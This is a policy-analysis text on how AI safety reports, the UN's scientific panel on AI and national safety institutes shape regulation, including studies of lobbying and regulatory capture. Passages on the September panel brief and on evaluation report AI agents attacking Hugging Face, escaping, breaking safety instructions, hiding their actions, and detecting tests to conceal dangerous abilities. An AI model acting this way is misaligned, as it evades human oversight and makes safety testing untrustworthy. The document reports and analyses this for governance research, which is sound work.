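Ministers have praised the report. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called it "an essential tool for policymakers" in a foreword to the 2026 edition, and his Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote another foreword. The organisers promised in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that its findings would inform discussions at India's summit that month. These statements show that ministers wanted to be associated with the report, but they do not identify a decision that it changed. When Narayan described the dangers of AI to Parliament in September, he began with a measurement from the UK institute.

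Australia shows the difference between citing a report and acting on it. Its industry department published an online summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, and named the country's representative on the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. But ministers kept relying on existing laws until the Medicare breach.

The report has had a clearer effect on research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agreed list of problems for scientists to work on, draws its proposals from the report and similar lists. Its steering committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Wan Sie Lee. This is instrumental use, but by researchers rather than lawmakers.

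Some of the report's content also resembles binding or semi-binding rules. The report covers most of the risks that companies must assess under the EU's code of practice. Bengio helped to lead the drafting of the code, so he may have carried ideas from one document to the other. But companies and safety institutes were already testing for most of these dangers, and the terminology differs. "Systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most advanced models in the AI Act, but harm from the widespread use of AI, such as lost jobs, in the report.

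California's law has a similar link. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the first two names on the California experts' report, were both in the writing group for the 2026 edition, and Bommasani had also worked on the 2025 one. Both texts address what governments should do when the evidence is incomplete. Here too, the overlap in people makes it hard to tell whether a document had any influence of its own.

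The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. The UN panel adopted the term and made it one of its main findings. This is a good example of conceptual use, but the idea does not favour either side. A minister who wants to postpone a law can cite the danger of acting early, as British ministers in effect did in 2024, and the law's supporters can cite the danger of waiting.

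### The American refusal

The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to endorse the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The US Commerce Department had appeared among the supporters of the 2025 edition. According to Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), the advisory panel had members from 30 countries in November 2025. By February 2026 it had members from 29, and the United States was not among them.

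No other government is known to have refused to endorse the report. Many countries, including Russia, have no nominee on the panel, but that does not mean they rejected it. Endorsement is also a loose term, because the International AI Safety Report states that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

The reason for the refusal is unclear. American officials may have disliked the content, or the government may simply have been withdrawing from international bodies, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The refusal had little practical effect at first, because the report did not depend on American approval and the largest American developers still reviewed it. But the government with the most power over those developers no longer endorsed the findings, which makes it easier for officials in Washington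 to ignore them.

### From a UN advisory body to a permanent panel

The UN took a slower route, but its advice led to new institutions:

1. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a temporary High-level Advisory Body on AI.
2. In September 2024 the body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and a fund to help poorer countries, among other measures.
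3. Later that month, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact and agreed in it to create the panel and the dialogue.
4. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325.
5. In 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

Within a year of the advisers' final report, governments had created two of the bodies it recommended, which makes this one of the clearest cases of instrumental use in the field. The advisers had some advantages. The secretary-general who appointed them also ran the organisation that would host the new bodies, and governments already knew the model from climate science.

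Governments were also selective, accepting two proposals that cost little and were not binding. The fund was still a proposal when the panel reported in July 2026. The United Nations advisers had also discussed creating an international AI agency but did not propose it at that stage.

The panel's members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. Resolution 79/325 restricts the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons or military forms of chemical and biological misuse.

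The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers much more than the most advanced models. Its seven subjects include health, education, human rights, culture and the safety of children. It found, for example, that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China 15%. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with at least seven million speakers, had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The International AI Safety Report had narrowed its scope for its second edition, partly to avoid duplicating this wider work.

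The UN experts counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that few included a way to measure whether they worked in practice. They warned that governance could become symbolic as a result. They also called the UN a "promising option" as host for permanent talks between companies, governments and scientists.

### Geneva and after

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* records that the UN convened all 193 member states for the first dialogue. The panel presented its findings there, according to the sustainable development news service IISD. Guterres had told governments "Do not wait" when he launched the panel's report (United Nations, 2026). "Now the question is, will its Member States move?" Ressa told UN News (2026).

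The dialogue cannot make binding rules, which would still need a treaty or a national law. It also competes with other forums. Within about six weeks that summer, G7 leaders met AI executives in France, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai while promoting a new World AI Cooperation Organization. A government that disliked the discussion in Geneva could put its effort into a forum it preferred.

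The panel reacted more quickly to the attack on Hugging Face, publishing a brief on 21 September, about two months later. It summarised the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long argued that loss of control requires a system with a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three were now present together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

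The two groups defined loss of control differently, which partly explains why this appears to reverse the February judgement that current systems could not cause it. In the February report, loss of control means that nobody controls a system and there is no clear way to regain control. In the September brief, it means only that people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Since people did stop the agents, the incident fits the second definition far better than the first. The evidence had also become more worrying, but quoting both findings without the definitions would exaggerate how far scientific opinion had moved.

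Bengio also addressed the UN Security Council that week. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he described the danger as "an unprecedented threat" and accused the companies of racing to build stronger systems without convincing safeguards. He was entitled to say so, but he leads two bodies that must not prescribe policy, and critics who already doubt the danger may find it hard to separate his opinions from their findings. The panel has some protection against this because its 40 members must broadly agree on a report and UN officials cannot change it.

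### Has the panel changed a national rule?

The panel has probably not yet influenced the rules that governments adopted or announced in 2026. Its first report was five months old in early December 2026, and those rules have better-documented causes. The EU and California had passed their laws before the panel had any members. Australia's regulator followed the Medicare breach, and Andy Burnham credited his proposals to the companies, the UK institute and other leaders.

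Burnham's principles overlap with the September brief, in which the panel reviewed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. But British officials and MPs had been discussing both ideas for months, and aviation is a common comparison. The brief may have given these ideas some extra authority.

The panel could have more influence on countries without an institute of their own. Citing the UN's trade and development body, it reported that 118 countries, most of them poorer, take no part in the main international discussions on AI governance. British ministers can consult more than 100 technical staff about a new model, but many governments have no such experts. For them, the panel may be the only independent source with official standing. If one of these countries relied on the panel's findings in a new national strategy, that would be better evidence of influence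 than speeches in Geneva.

### The comparison with the climate panel

People often compare these bodies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies set up in 1988. The IPCC relies on volunteer scientists to assess published research and conducts none itself. It aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, a principle the UN's AI panel has adopted almost word for word.

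A shared evidence base on AI, like the one on climate, lets governments that disagree about what to do at least begin from the same facts. It also means that a small country does not have to rely on a large one's scientists or on a company. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed a climate convention two years later. That history is encouraging for the UN panel, but a scientific body can help produce a treaty without producing strict national rules, and emissions continued to rise for decades after the convention.

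The International AI Safety Report adopts only part of the IPCC's government review process. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow and can soften the language but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The AI report needs no such approval, so its writers can publish quickly and ministers don't control the wording, but governments are less committed to the findings. The United States could comment on the 2026 report and decline to sign it without affecting the text.

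The IPCC's major assessments have usually come out six or seven years apart, which would be too slow for AI. The International AI Safety Report is annual, but the 2026 edition, which covered research published before December 2025, still aged quickly. By July, Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network and OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company. Short updates and thematic briefs are a sensible response, but faster work leaves less time for review. The UN panel released an unedited version of its September brief so that world leaders would have it during their meetings in New York.

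Access to data is the hardest difference between AI and climate science to overcome. Climate scientists can use public measurements from satellites, ships and weather stations, whereas AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their own models. The panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and wrote that without independent checks, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". AI models that can detect when they are being tested add another difficulty, which climate scientists don't face.

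New laws are beginning to produce better data, but international scientists may not get to see it, because most of what companies send to the EU's AI Office and California's emergency office is confidential. California's first public summary of incidents is due in January 2027, in time for the UN panel to use it in the annual report it is preparing for the second dialogue, in New York in May.

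## What researchers have found about these bodies across countries

Researchers began comparing AI safety institutes less than a year after the first ones opened. The early studies mostly describe mandates and budgets. In later studies, researchers rated the institutes' independence, counted who testified or commented, and asked experts how companies influence policy.

### Comparing the institutes

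*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared bodies in seven jurisdictions. It grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical bodies that focused on testing and had no regulatory powers. France put more emphasis on innovation, and the researchers thought a second wave with that emphasis might appeal to developing countries.

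The 2024 comparison was soon out of date, since two of the three first-wave institutes had dropped "safety" from their names by June 2025. It covers what the institutes did, not what changed as a result. Its budget figures, except Canada's, come from the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, so the two comparisons do not independently confirm each other. The Centre also cautioned that some institutes' stated goals may differ from their visible actions.

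Results are hard to compare partly because governments set few targets. Participants in an expert workshop suggested a wide variety of roles for institutes, as reported in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The Seoul statement that led to the international network of institutes did not define specific goals or mechanisms for cooperation, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

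Researchers writing in 2026 therefore set their own standards. Adan and colleagues asked who has power over an evaluation, whether the evaluator's access will last, whether the test suits local conditions, how independent the evaluator is and who gets credit. They rated Kenya's independence in the network's test of AI agents as "minimal", even though Kenyan staff wrote tasks and are listed as co-authors. The documents did not show that Kenya could have started further runs or continued the evaluation alone. An undocumented agreement could change that rating.

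*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses the UK institute similarly, rating it "adequate" on accountability, because of its published reports and free testing software, but "failing" on corrigibility, the capacity to get problems corrected. A law requiring evaluations would have greatly changed the second rating. Both studies identify control over access to models and tests as the main weakness. But their ratings are expert judgments about how the bodies work, and a body with a poor rating could still have changed a decision.

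### Who testifies and who comments

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The 21 witnesses listed in the study's appendix were a more mixed group than that.

| Affiliation when testifying | Witnesses |
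|---|---|
| Technology companies | 9 |
| Universities | 7 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |
| None listed (formerly OpenAI) | 1 |

Technology companies therefore employed 43% of the witnesses. The share rises to 62% with the four others whom Leach labels as having present or past industry ties. But that wider group includes both the head of OpenAI and Yoshua Bengio, who asked the senators for national and international rules.

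Leach also identifies three assumptions in the testimony: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American values depend on American companies. Leach says industry witnesses promoted these ideas and senators adopted them, but the order of events does not always support this. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and Nvidia's William Dally used the same image at the third, though both may have been repeating a cliché.

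Written consultations can attract a different mix of participants. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares who answered government requests for comment on AI in three countries. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 24%, and think tanks and universities 15%. The mix varied considerably between countries, partly because governments publicised and designed their consultations differently.

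The largest of these studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI consultations and proposed rules from ten US federal agencies. The researchers used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against comments they annotated by hand. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

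This is evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, at least in public comments, though companies can still use lobbying and the press. The study is more informative about organisations than about the public, because the researchers excluded more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also could not measure influence, since many of the consultations had not led to a regulation.

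### How companies influence policy

Much corporate influence happens in private, so some researchers have relied on interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. They spoke to experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

The researchers defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, neither a weak law nor heavy lobbying is enough to prove capture. The experts most often described these channels of influence:

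| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda for policymakers | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors. The counts measure how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviewer had shown the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers.

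*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) recorded 249 signs of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. Ten of the articles described people moving between government and industry or holding conflicting roles. Six of those concerned the United States, three Britain and one France. The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles sampled around the first three AI summits.

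The categories were also difficult to apply. Two people read each article, and at first they chose the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but state that their study does not measure its extent.

Industry ties also affect the research that advisers use. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article in which 17 scholars called for evidence-based AI policy. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies. Policymakers might have read it differently if they had known, though the ties do not prove that the scholars' arguments were wrong.

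### Criticisms of the institutes and the replies

Critics worry that institutes will go easy on the companies that supply them with models and many of their staff. Araujo and colleagues reply that institutes can reduce this risk by being transparent and leaving regulation to other agencies. But institutes do not fully control how transparent they are. The White House, for example, reportedly halted the US institute's reviews.

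*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes stronger safeguards for outside auditors, which institutes could adapt. Auditors would disclose financial relationships, wait through a cooling-off period before moving to or from a company, and choose their own measures of safety. Cooling-off periods would make it harder for institutes to find people with current skills, because few people know how to attack a frontier model and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. The safeguards also would not stop a company from withholding a model.

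A second criticism is that testing a model in isolation cannot show its effects in all the settings where people use it. Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made this argument in 2024, and Araujo and colleagues summarise it. For example, the same model might help a programmer but treat job applicants unfairly. Defenders of the institutes answer that agencies for health, employment or finance understand those settings better, while a specialist institute can keep up with the most advanced models. This division of labour works only if the other agencies have adequate powers and skills. In Britain, a parliamentary committee found the law on such harms patchy and confused.

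Davies, Strait and Birtwistle also argued that developers can game tests, so the results may give false assurance. Models that can detect when they are being tested add to this problem, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites detection accuracy of up to 80%.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if models can detect the test and hide a dangerous ability. Suppose that 20% of models have such an ability, and that a test finds it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 2%. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and hide the ability, the test finds it only 45% of the time, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 12%.

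The institutes' best reply is that they do not certify models as safe, but a customer or minister may still treat a test that finds no problems as proof of safety.

The last criticism is that voluntary testing makes governments less willing to regulate. Australia's 2025 plan, which introduced an institute while dropping the proposed guardrails, supports this view. But South Korea provided for an institute in the same law that created binding safety duties, so a government can have both. Araujo and colleagues also suggest that combining technical staff and regulatory powers in one agency might make the rules technically sounder.

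### What makes advice effective

Legal powers, money, the right to publish, a political sponsor and good timing could all make advice more effective. For AI bodies, the evidence on these factors comes from a few cases that support different conclusions.

| Factor | Case that supports it | Case that complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The EU's AI Office formally demanded answers about escaped agents | The UK institute tested Claude Mythos without such powers, months before EU testers had access |
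| Budget | The well-funded UK institute built software that other institutes use | The US institute reached agreements with five leading developers on $10 million a year |
| Right to publish | The UK institute's open letter gave the prime minister a text to read to MPs | The same institute says that its private reports led companies to fix flaws |
| Political sponsor | California's governor signed a law that drew on his own panel's report | Two senators sponsored licensing after their hearings, but Congress did not pass it |
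| Timing after an incident | Australia announced a regulator about two months after learning of the Medicare breach | Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December, despite the attack on Hugging Face |

Timing has the strongest support as an explanation for these bodies' influence, because incidents preceded new measures in several countries. But governments can respond to an incident without following expert advice. A sponsor probably matters too, since Australia's guardrails lost momentum after the minister behind them left office. However, it is hard to separate a sponsor's effect from the sponsor's existing agreement with the advice. Funding seems to improve a body's tests more reliably than it increases its influence over ministers. Legal powers clearly help a body obtain information, but the EU has used its powers too little to show whether they change companies' behaviour.

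Tran and colleagues review research on advice to American regulators outside AI, where there is more data. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. These studies suggest that resources and technical detail help commenters influence regulators. However, US law requires agencies to consider comments on proposed rules, whereas ministers can usually ignore an institute's report.

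### The problem of cause and effect

None of these studies measures the causal effect of an AI institute, panel or hearing on policy. The closest design comes from a study of American rulemaking, in which Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and checked whether the binding text changed when agencies cited public comments. The text did not change in about two-thirds of the citations. This method separates advice that officials only acknowledged from advice that may have changed a rule.

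The method still doesn't prove cause, because an agency might have changed the text anyway, or several groups might have asked for the same change. A researcher could apply it to AI laws that exist in several drafts, such as California's, but would face the same problem.

Comparing countries before and after they opened an institute would be harder still. There are few institutes, and many opened between November 2023 and the end of 2024. Governments that were already worried about AI may have been more likely both to open an institute and to regulate. New models and incidents also affected many countries at once, which leaves no good comparison group.

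Sudden interruptions to an institute's work offer a better opportunity to measure its effect. One example is the 17-day gap in the UK institute's access in September 2026, which does not appear to have been caused by the quality of its advice. A researcher could compare the safeguards of models released with and without British testing. But few models come out in 17 days, and the developers and US agencies were still running their own tests during the gap.
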